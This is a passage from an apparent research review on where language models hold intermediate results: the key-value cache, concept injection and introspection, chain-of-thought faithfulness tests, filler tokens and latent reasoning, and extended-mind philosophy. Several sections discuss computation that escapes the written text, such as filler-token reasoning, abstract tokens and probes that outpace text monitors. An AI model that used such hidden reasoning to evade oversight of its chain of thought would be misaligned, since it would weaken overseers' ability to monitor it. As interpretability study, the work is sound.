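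This tests the cache more directly than the hidden-state swaps in earlier sections. Replacing the hidden state at "le" also changes everything computed at that position in later layers. In this test, the model has already computed every layer at that position, so the change can affect the output only when later positions read the altered keys and values.

The outputs became much longer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote an average of 297 tokens across four benchmarks, up from 156, compared with 175 when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". The effect on accuracy was mixed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, all six small and medium-sized models improved, by 0.9 to 5.0 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, four improved by less than a point and two got worse. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, five of the six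 did slightly worse on GSM8K with steering.

Belitsky and colleagues also made separate vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The answers had the intended form 95% of the time for both numbered steps and chains of "if … then", and 90% for analogies, but only 35% for a strategy followed by a solution and 15% for annotated deductions. They conclude that the cache encodes stylistic signals.

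The experiment shows that a change at one cached position can shape hundreds of later tokens, but it is weaker evidence that models normally store a reasoning style there. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was highest with a value coefficient of about 6, which made the added vector about six times the average difference between real prompts. Changing the key coefficient between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, which suggests that the effect came mostly from the altered value vector and less from how strongly later positions attended to it.

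### A concept injected and then removed

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) indirectly altered the cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model, and then asked the model about it. In the first message, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model, and a fixed reply follows. While the model processed this exchange, the team added a vector for a concept, such as cats or death, to its states in layers 21 to 42.

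They then removed the vector and added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. They supplied the opening words "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. The text was the same with and without the injection, and the model wrote none of it. When the model processed the question, the two runs differed only in the cache from the first exchange.

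With a plain description of the injection, the probability of "yes" hardly moved, from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how information flows through the cache and quoted the abstract of an earlier paper on introspection in Claude models. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Counting both conditions equally, that is an accuracy of

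(39.9% + 99.2%) / 2 ≈ 70%

where 50% is chance. Because the document is part of the first message, it also adds tokens whose states carry the injected concept. Filler text of the same length controls for this, and neither the filler nor any other document raised accuracy above 57%.

Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points on factual questions with clear answers, which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". Random vectors of the same length also had almost no effect on the question about injected thoughts. The control is less clean for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Answers to those questions moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the answers about injection.

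The cache also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used vocabulary projection to read its choice from the upper layers. To score the choices, they used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ over x, y of p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

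Here X is the injected concept and Y is the choice. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and random guessing would give 0. The score was 0.61 bits with the plain description, 1.05 with the explanatory document, and 1.66 with the best of 24 prompts. With that best prompt, the readout was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

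Researchers disagree about whether this is introspection. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such readouts show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Accuracy was often higher when the model was asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", which it could answer from the lingering concept alone. Accuracy was also fairly high when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had retrained the weights, so the model apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention had occurred.

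The concept wasn't in the text and wasn't injected during the second message, but it still changed the result, so the cached keys and values must have carried it. The experiment doesn't narrow the location further, because the injection covered every token of the first exchange and altered the cache in all the layers above it. Tests on two larger models also found signals. The explanatory document raised accuracy to 89% in Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B.

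In their post, vgel and colleagues conclude that transformers are "stateful within a conversation". This is right in the sense that computation at later positions uses the results of earlier computation as well as the words. But the cache held content independent of the text only because of an outside intervention. In an ordinary run, the text and the weights determine every entry. The cache can still hold something not stated in the text, such as "Seattle" at "le", but anyone with the text and the model could recompute it.

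### Reading the cache from outside

Steering and injection put information into the cache, whereas Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, tried to extract what is normally there. They averaged the keys and values of Llama 3.1 8B over tokens, heads and layers, and used the result to classify short texts. Accuracy on four tasks ranged from 35% to 63%, compared with 71% to 95% for a Google model built to produce text embeddings.

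That average discards a lot of information, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the cache holds. They also don't show whether hidden states would work better. Xing and colleagues report scores for hidden states that match those for the cache to the fourth decimal place on all four tasks. Two different inputs are unlikely to produce the same results, so one set of scores may be a copying error.

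They also used the cache to estimate whether a model had solved a problem correctly. For each token t of the solution, they averaged its value vectors over the layers to get a vector e(t), then measured how far and in what direction this vector moved from one token to the next. One version of the score is

average over t of [ α ‖e(t+1) − e(t)‖ + β × angle between e(t+1) and e(t) ]

where α and β are weights. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems, this score separated right from wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.75. The best simple measure of the model's confidence reached only 0.47, which is about chance. On the MATH benchmark, the cache had almost no advantage (0.64 against 0.63).

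The results for Qwen2-7B look stronger, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89, but the simple confidence measures used for comparison scored far below chance, at 0.12 to 0.16 on MATH and about 0.05 on TheoremQA. A score of 0.05 means that a measure almost always ranks wrong answers above right ones, so reversing its ranking would give 0.95. The best simple measure, if reversed, would beat the cache on both benchmarks.

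Xing and colleagues' last application decides when a model should reason at length. A small network reads the averaged cache after the prompt and predicts the problem's difficulty. If it predicts high difficulty, the model reasons in writing before it answers. With the version that makes one decision per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 91.4% of GSM8K problems using 554 tokens on average. Always reasoning gave 93.3% with 1,632 tokens, and never reasoning gave 90.4% with 211. The cache therefore seems to contain a usable signal of difficulty, at least for Qwen3-8B. For a DeepSeek model, accuracy and length on GSM8K were the same as with no reasoning, so the method apparently never turned reasoning on. All these applications are evidence only that the information can be decoded from the cache.

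*When Hidden States Drift* compares the cache with hidden states as a source for predicting several tokens ahead. It studies speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Many draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, and their predictions get worse with each further step.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because a hidden state summarizes the context for predicting the next token. If "le" gets an attention weight of 0.01 now, its value contributes almost nothing to the current state, even if the token three steps later depends on it. The cache stores the value at "le" separately, so a later query could give it a weight of 0.65. By this reasoning, a draft model that reads the cache should have an advantage at later steps if it can form suitable queries.

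They trained draft models for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the rate at which the large model accepts the first, fourth and seventh guesses.

| What the draft model reads | Layers | First | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the large model | 1 | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.236 |
| Cache | 1 | 0.494 | 0.381 | 0.353 |
| Cache | 4 | 0.614 | 0.527 | 0.495 |
| Hidden states | 1 | 0.638 | 0.511 | 0.469 |
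| Both | 1 | 0.650 | 0.527 | 0.490 |

The cache is clearly informative, since it roughly doubles the rate for the first guess. A one-layer draft model that reads only the cache still does worse at every step than one that reads hidden states. A four-layer model that reads only the cache does worse than the hidden-state model on the first guess but does better by the fourth, as predicted. However, this comparison is unequal because the table has no four-layer model that reads hidden states. The combined model supports the prediction better because it has only one layer and its advantage is largest at the later steps, though it also has an extra attention component.

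The advantage almost disappeared in a larger test with four times as much training data. The large model accepted an average of 5.04 tokens per check with both inputs and 5.01 with hidden states alone, and reading the cache made drafting about 5–10% slower. Liu and colleagues think more data may have let the model given only hidden states recover part of what the cache had supplied. If so, the hidden states already contained that part, and the cache only made it easier to extract.

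### One position or the whole cache?

An attention head adds up values from many positions, so its output at "downtown" need not match any single cache entry. One entry may still be the main source for the Space Needle's city, since blocking attention to the last subject token produces most of the effect of blocking attention to the whole name. Other information may not be in any single entry. For example, if Alice and Carol are both tall, the fact that they match may not be represented at any position until a later one attends to both descriptions.

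It is more useful to specify which cache entries have to change before the output changes than to say that the whole cache holds such a fact. The cache normally contains enough to continue the text exactly as the model would, so the whole cache could be said to hold almost anything the model can work out from the text. Changing one position was enough for cache steering, but in the experiments with five demonstrations of a task, replacing the states at the last demonstration alone had no effect.

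Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, looked at how information is spread over text that the model itself writes. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and the researchers took the top-layer state at each one. They compared single states with the average

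h(mean) = (1/128) Σ over t of h(t)

To judge these vectors, they used a separate vision model's representations of the actual images. Let u(i) be the language model's vector for caption i, and v(i) the vision model's vector for the matching image. They computed two tables of similarities:

A(i, j) = u(i) · u(j)

B(i, j) = v(i) · v(j)

A score called centred kernel alignment measures how well the tables agree. It is high if captions with similar vectors belong to images to which the vision model also gives similar vectors.

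The average over all generated tokens scored higher than the state at any single token. Wang and colleagues also divided each text into thirds, averaged each third, and tried 210 ways of weighting the three averages. Mixtures scored higher than any third alone for the captions, mathematics problems, science questions and proteins. They conclude that different parts of a generated text carry complementary information.

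Averaging the prompt tokens gave no such benefit. The average was about as good as the best tokens near the end, presumably because earlier tokens can't attend to the whole caption. The generated tokens also scored much higher overall than the prompt tokens (0.410 against 0.184 for averaged states). This gap may overstate the difference, because the paper uses top-layer states by default and prompt tokens did best in the middle layers.

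Averaging could have helped just by cancelling noise. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the averaged vectors. The noise lowered the score when captions and images matched, but when they shuffled the pairs, the averaged vectors no longer scored higher than the noisy ones. This makes it unlikely that averaging raises the score regardless of content, but it doesn't show that the model itself averages anything.

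The model can't combine these vectors through attention because they are top-layer states, which never enter the cache for later positions to read. Lower layers may hold the same information, but a head there would read keys and values and weight them according to its query, rather than giving each token an equal weight of 1/128. Wang and colleagues also note that one can't feed the averaged vectors back into the model to continue the text, probably because they differ too much from the states it normally computes.

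In another of their experiments, the model wrote several texts for the same caption, using different random seeds. Mixing the averages from three of these runs again gave a higher score than any single run. No position in one run can read the cache of another, so the model can't have combined this information. A mixture can be a better summary simply because each text contains something that the others lack.

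To test whether the model combines positions within one text, researchers would have to change the cached entries instead of averaging the states. They could replace the entries for one third of a description at a time with entries from another scene, then replace several thirds together, and measure how much the continuation changes. If replacing any one third had little effect but replacing all three changed the scene, the model would be drawing on copies of the same information. If each replacement changed a different detail, the model would be drawing on different information from each third.

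## Generated text as the place where a representation is held

The key-value cache holds intermediate results that may never appear in the output. A model can also write such a result into the text. If someone asks it for the mayor of the city with the Space Needle, it can first write "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and continue from there. The city's name is then in the text, where the model and its users can read it.

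### From a hidden state to a token and back

Once the model has written "The Space Needle is in", its top-layer state at "in" gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The model samples one token, w, and the embedding of that token, E(w), starts the next column of the grid:

w ~ softmax( U h(t, top) )

h(t+1, 0) = E(w)

Information passed on through generated text has to fit into the choice of a single token at each step. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that choice can convey at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, though nobody knows how much of that space a model uses. If the state gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.6 and "Tacoma" 0.4, the token would record only which one the model picked.

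Most tokens convey far less than 17 bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits to what the earlier text implied. If the model always picks the most likely token, the text it generates adds no information in this sense.

Writing out an intermediate result helps mainly because more layers can then process it. If a 32-layer model works out the city at layer 20, it has only 12 layers left to find the mayor, and some two-fact questions seem to fail for this reason. Once the model has written "Seattle", the city has its own token position, where it can go through enrichment from the first layer, like any other name in the input.

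Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this process to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You might do several calculations in your head and write down only the result, so the board needn't show how you got there. In their notation, S(k) is the text after k steps and M is the model:

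S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M( S(k) )

*State over Tokens* calls the text the only carrier of information between steps, because the model could recompute the cache from it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads", which are attention heads that attend to tokens the model has already generated and carry interim results forward.

### Is the cache denser than the text?

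Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KV-PRM*, claim to prove that the cache holds more information per position than text does. They assume that every hidden state is a sum of d independent directions, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, where d is the length of the state. Expressing the cache of L tokens in text without loss would then take a number of tokens of at least the order of

d × L / log |V|

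where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For d = 4,096, the coefficients at one position have 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible combinations. That amounts to about 6,500 bits, or as much as 380 tokens can convey.

Real features probably vary in strength, which makes the assumption doubtful. The count also treats the coefficients as free to vary independently, which is a larger problem. Since the text and the weights normally determine the cache, L tokens can't produce more different caches than there are texts of L tokens, so the cache also holds at most 17 bits per token. The proof describes how much a cache of that format could hold, which is more than it ever holds in an ordinary run.

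The practical results fit this interpretation. Kuang and colleagues trained two scorers to judge whether a partial solution was on the right track. One processes the whole text again, while the other adds a single token that reads the existing cache. Using the cache gave little or no advantage in accuracy. On the MATH benchmark with Qwen3-8B, a tree search solved 69.6% of the problems with the cache-reading scorer and 68.9% with the text-reading one. But the cache-reading scorer took only 4.6 milliseconds to score a 4,096-token solution, compared with 172 for the other, because it didn't have to process the text again.

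### Tests of whether a model uses what it has written

Whether the written word "Seattle" holds the encoding depends on three things: whether the text determines the model's later states, whether the model uses the word's content, and whether that content belongs to the text or arises only when the text is read. The text normally determines the later states, but this is a weak condition, because "The Space Needle is in downtown" also determines a state that encodes Seattle, even though it doesn't contain the word.

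To find out whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

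They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording.

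A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, depended on the reasoning text more than answers on any other task except algebra did, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Current reasoning models write much longer texts, but they may need little of that text on easy questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The probes could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the text, especially on recall questions. Using the probes to stop the reasoning early removed up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and up to 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

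A sharper test sets the written reasoning against other evidence. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a false one and had models reason from the altered passage. They then gave the models the original passage instead when it was time to answer. In the running example, the model would have concluded "Portland" from the altered passage and would then answer with a passage that places the tower in Seattle.

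The experiment used two arrangements of the same reasoning and evidence. In the first, the reasoning came after the evidence, in the model's thinking section, and the model answered immediately. In the second, a new request included the reasoning in the user's message, followed by the evidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from two passages, gpt-oss-20b gave the answer supported by the evidence in 24% of conflicts in the first arrangement and 78% in the second. Across all models tested in the first arrangement, 66–87% of answers repeated the outdated conclusion.

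When reasoning and evidence agreed, deleting the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 4.7 percentage points in both arrangements, so a deletion test alone would not have revealed the difference between them. In two of the three models that answered in both arrangements, the order of the inputs accounted for most of the gap, so the influence of a written conclusion depends partly on its position.

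The models relied mainly on the conclusion of the reasoning. Given only its last line, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored within 2 points of their accuracy with the whole text, while removing that line lowered their accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. Li and colleagues also replaced the right answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage. The four Qwen3 models they tested then gave that title as their answer in 28–42% of cases, even with the full evidence available.

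Models can recover from false statements if they can continue reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine reasoning models at five points in their solutions. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and other material, then sampled eight continuations each time. In most conditions, the majority of continuations were still correct for nearly all problems. The models often wrote "Wait" after the inserted text and then corrected the error.

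Such a recovery doesn't show that the model ignored the text, because a model has to read an error to correct it. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models could solve, so the models had a good chance of finding the answer again. Li and colleagues' models had to answer immediately, so they couldn't write a correction first.

Of the interventions, paraphrasing the reasoning while keeping its content lowered accuracy most consistently. The paraphrase removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. About 15% of sentences express doubt in normal reasoning, compared with 8% after a paraphrase. When the paraphrase came early, four of five models wrote about 60% less. This differs from the 2023 result, perhaps because the newer models use phrases such as "let me check" to start a correction. The interventions aren't directly comparable,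 because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning up to that point while the others changed a single step.

Deleting a result and sampling only one continuation can mislead, because the model may write the result again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient individual sentences are. If the model wrote "Seattle" again in every continuation, deleting the word once would have little effect on the answer, even though the model used it each time.

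### Filler tokens

A model can also benefit from tokens with no relevant content. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. In 2024, however, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers can learn to compute over such filler tokens, but only with special training on reasoning whose steps can run in parallel.

Some recent models do this without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a result by Ryan Greenblatt that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. In their own experiments, Brauer, Verdun and Marks put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The type and number of filler tokens differ between entries.

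| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Filler before the question didn't help, as the causal mask would suggest, because those positions can't read the question.

In the addition task, Brauer and colleagues used vocabulary projection to look for the numbers at the filler dots. The first recalled number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

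They then swapped the cache entries at the dots from one run to another, leaving the text unchanged. For questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, they paired questions with the same given number but different facts. Copying the entries at 100 dots from the first run into the second raised the first run's answer from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the second run's candidate tokens. The second run gave that answer in 13% of cases.

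Position also mattered with two recalled numbers. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved the other run's answer up by 65 places. Copying the remaining 41 positions moved it up by 12, and copying the whole filler region moved it up by 70.

The numbers were therefore in the cache entries at the dots and not in the dots themselves, which are the same for every question. Filler such as dots provides more positions at which to compute, but unlike a written word, it can't return a result to the first layer for further processing. A dot's column starts with the embedding of a dot, so whatever it reads from the question at layer 20 can be processed only by the layers above 20.

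The layout of the chain of equations fits this account. With filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same layer order as without them, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is a visual summary of a single task.

The benefit of filler also varies a lot:

- *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no effect when it combined results from many benchmarks for frontier models. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models moderately, perhaps because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first.
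- *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks. All types of filler helped it to count variables, and none helped with arithmetic. In multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the names of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero. Filler never matched written reasoning.
- *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that smaller models generally gained more on multiple-choice questions, which makes it unlikely that only very large models can use filler.

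### Passing a hidden state forward instead of a token

With dots, a model computes without writing anything relevant, but each new column still starts from a token. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the token from some steps. The top-layer state at one position becomes the input at the next:

h(t+1, 0) = h(t, top)

Feeding the top-layer state back as input avoids the 17-bit limit. A state that favours "Seattle" over "Tacoma" by 0.6 to 0.4 can pass on both candidates and their odds. Later positions can also use the top-layer state, which normally never enters the cache. The state goes back to the first layer and through the whole network again, as a written word does. The model needs training for this, because its top-layer states differ from the token embeddings it normally receives as input.

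In such a model, the intermediate result is in a vector and does not appear in the text. The model computes that vector from the prompt and the weights without sampling, so they still determine it. This is another reason not to conclude that the text holds the representation just because it determines the state.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a method between Coconut and ordinary written reasoning. It trains models to use "abstract tokens", which have no meaning in any human language, as a trace of their reasoning. Because the trace consists of tokens, each step can carry only a limited amount of information. If the model chose among 64 abstract tokens, each choice would convey at most 6 bits. A user couldn't tell what the tokens stand for by reading them, but an experimenter could exchange one for another and see how the answer changes.

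### Is the text part of the system?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether writing can be part of a mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that it can. They compare two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers its address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in his notebook. In their view, the entry guides Otto in the same way that memory guides Inga, so it should also count as part of his mind. Their argument requires that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts its contents.

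A written "Seattle" meets the first two conditions as long as it stays in the model's context. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) turns these conditions into a test for AI agents. A memory can be part of an agent's working memory if reading it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning, and it becomes part of working memory when the agent's program is set up to consult it. A store inside the agent's process, which takes about 100 microseconds to read, is eligible, while a store across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, is an external tool. Text in the context easily meets the time requirement because reading it is part of every step.

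It is less certain that generated text meets Clark and Chalmers' condition of trust. A model that continues directly from its own reasoning usually repeats the conclusion even when the evidence contradicts it, much as Otto relies on his notebook. If the same text appears in a user's message before the evidence, gpt-oss-20b usually gives the answer the evidence supports. Under Clark and Chalmers' conditions, the same sentence could therefore be part of the system when the model continues from it, but outside advice when it comes in a user's message.

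The notebook comparison is also inexact because Otto rereads the entry each time he needs it, while a model with a cache processes the token "Seattle" once and later positions use its stored keys and values. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) adds that later steps never read the characters on the screen, only the sequence of tokens. If someone changed "Seattle" to "Portland" in the stored text but left the cache alone, the model would continue as if it had written "Seattle". The comparison fits better when a conversation resumes after the server has deleted the cache, because the model then has to read the text again.

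Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, among the best-known critics of the argument, object that a close causal connection to a process doesn't make something part of that process. They also hold that cognitive states must have content of their own, whereas marks in a notebook mean something only by convention. On their view, the written "Seattle" is a tool, and a representation that belongs to the system could begin only inside the network.

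Two recent papers show how the same practice supports either view. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) groups the context window with a person's paper and a Turing machine's tape as working space outside a finite program, and considers this compatible with the extended mind. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) instead treats external memory as a cognitive artifact, a tool that changes the task. The model only has to recognise and use the city instead of recalling it, though it still does the interpreting. This is a good description of the benefit of writing "Seattle", and it doesn't require the text to be part of the system.

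### Content from a reader and content from a role

The objection about convention rests on a distinction between derived and original content. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection ‘locating representations in the brain’*, use the sign ">" as an example. It means "greater than" because people introduced it to mean that. Convention can't explain how brains represent anything, since the sign's meaning already depends on people's mental states. The written word "Seattle" likewise has derived content, which comes from the conventions of English and would remain even if the model never read the word again.

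A word can also have content because of what the system does with it. On some teleological theories, which explain content by biological function, the part of a system that consumes a signal determines what the signal means. Robins and De Brigard give the example of a paramecium that swims backwards when something disturbs its cilia. The organism uses the signal to avoid obstacles, so it means an obstacle even when the cause is a piece of food. In a language model, the consumers would be the later computations that read the token. If they use the token to find the mayor of Seattle, it stands for Seattle in the model too. These theories usually refer to evolution, so applying them to a language model would require accepting training as a substitute for it.

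What generated text means to a human reader can differ from how it functions in the program that wrote it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number depends on the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, so its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A human reader would take the fifth entry to mean 24, but the program would use it as 14.

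Levy and colleagues conclude that the text of a model's reasoning may mean something to the model other than its ordinary meaning. That is possible, but the editing tests show little sign of it on ordinary questions. Models often copied an inserted false answer. On HotpotQA, a summary made of sentences from the evidence worked almost as well as the model's own reasoning, which would be surprising if the model relied on a private code. Levy and colleagues also suggest that training on human language may favour reasoning that follows the ordinary meaning of the text.

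Even without a private code, the same text can have very different effects on different models. In one experiment, von Recum and colleagues stopped a solution after 30%, altered it and let a different model continue. QwQ-32B recovered in 97–99% of cases, whichever model had written the beginning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered in only 65–68%, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning. Because most of the solution was still unwritten, the result mainly reflects how well each model reasons, not how much content it got from the text.

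Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, offers another reason to attribute much of the content to the model's reading of the token. He suggests that some token encodings are purely nominal, meaning that relations between the symbols don't correspond to relations between the things they stand for. If "Seattle" were token 41,000 and "Portland" 97,000, the difference between the numbers wouldn't reflect any relation between the cities. The embeddings can place the cities near each other, and attention can compute with such relations. On Mallory's view, a relation between encodings represents something only if the system has operations that use it. The written token can therefore name the city, but the city's relations to others become available only once the model has read the token.

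*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey of philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four properties that researchers may require of a representation. A state can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, its format can make it usable, and the system can actually use it. The written "Seattle" carries information about the tower's city, which is useful for finding the mayor. Its format is very usable because the city is available from the first layer. The editing tests check whether the model actually uses the word, and the answer varies with the task and the arrangement of the text.

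A dot fails even the weakest of these conditions because it is the same for every question and so carries no information about the answer. The hidden states at the dots can meet all four conditions, and so could an abstract token, even though it has no conventional meaning.

Baker and colleagues start from the idea that representations are states internal to an agent, but they allow "internal" to include the body or even parts of the environment. If the context window counts as internal, a written "Seattle" that the model goes on to use is a representation in the system. If only the network's activations count, the word is an input, and the first internal representation of the written city is the state the model computes at that token.
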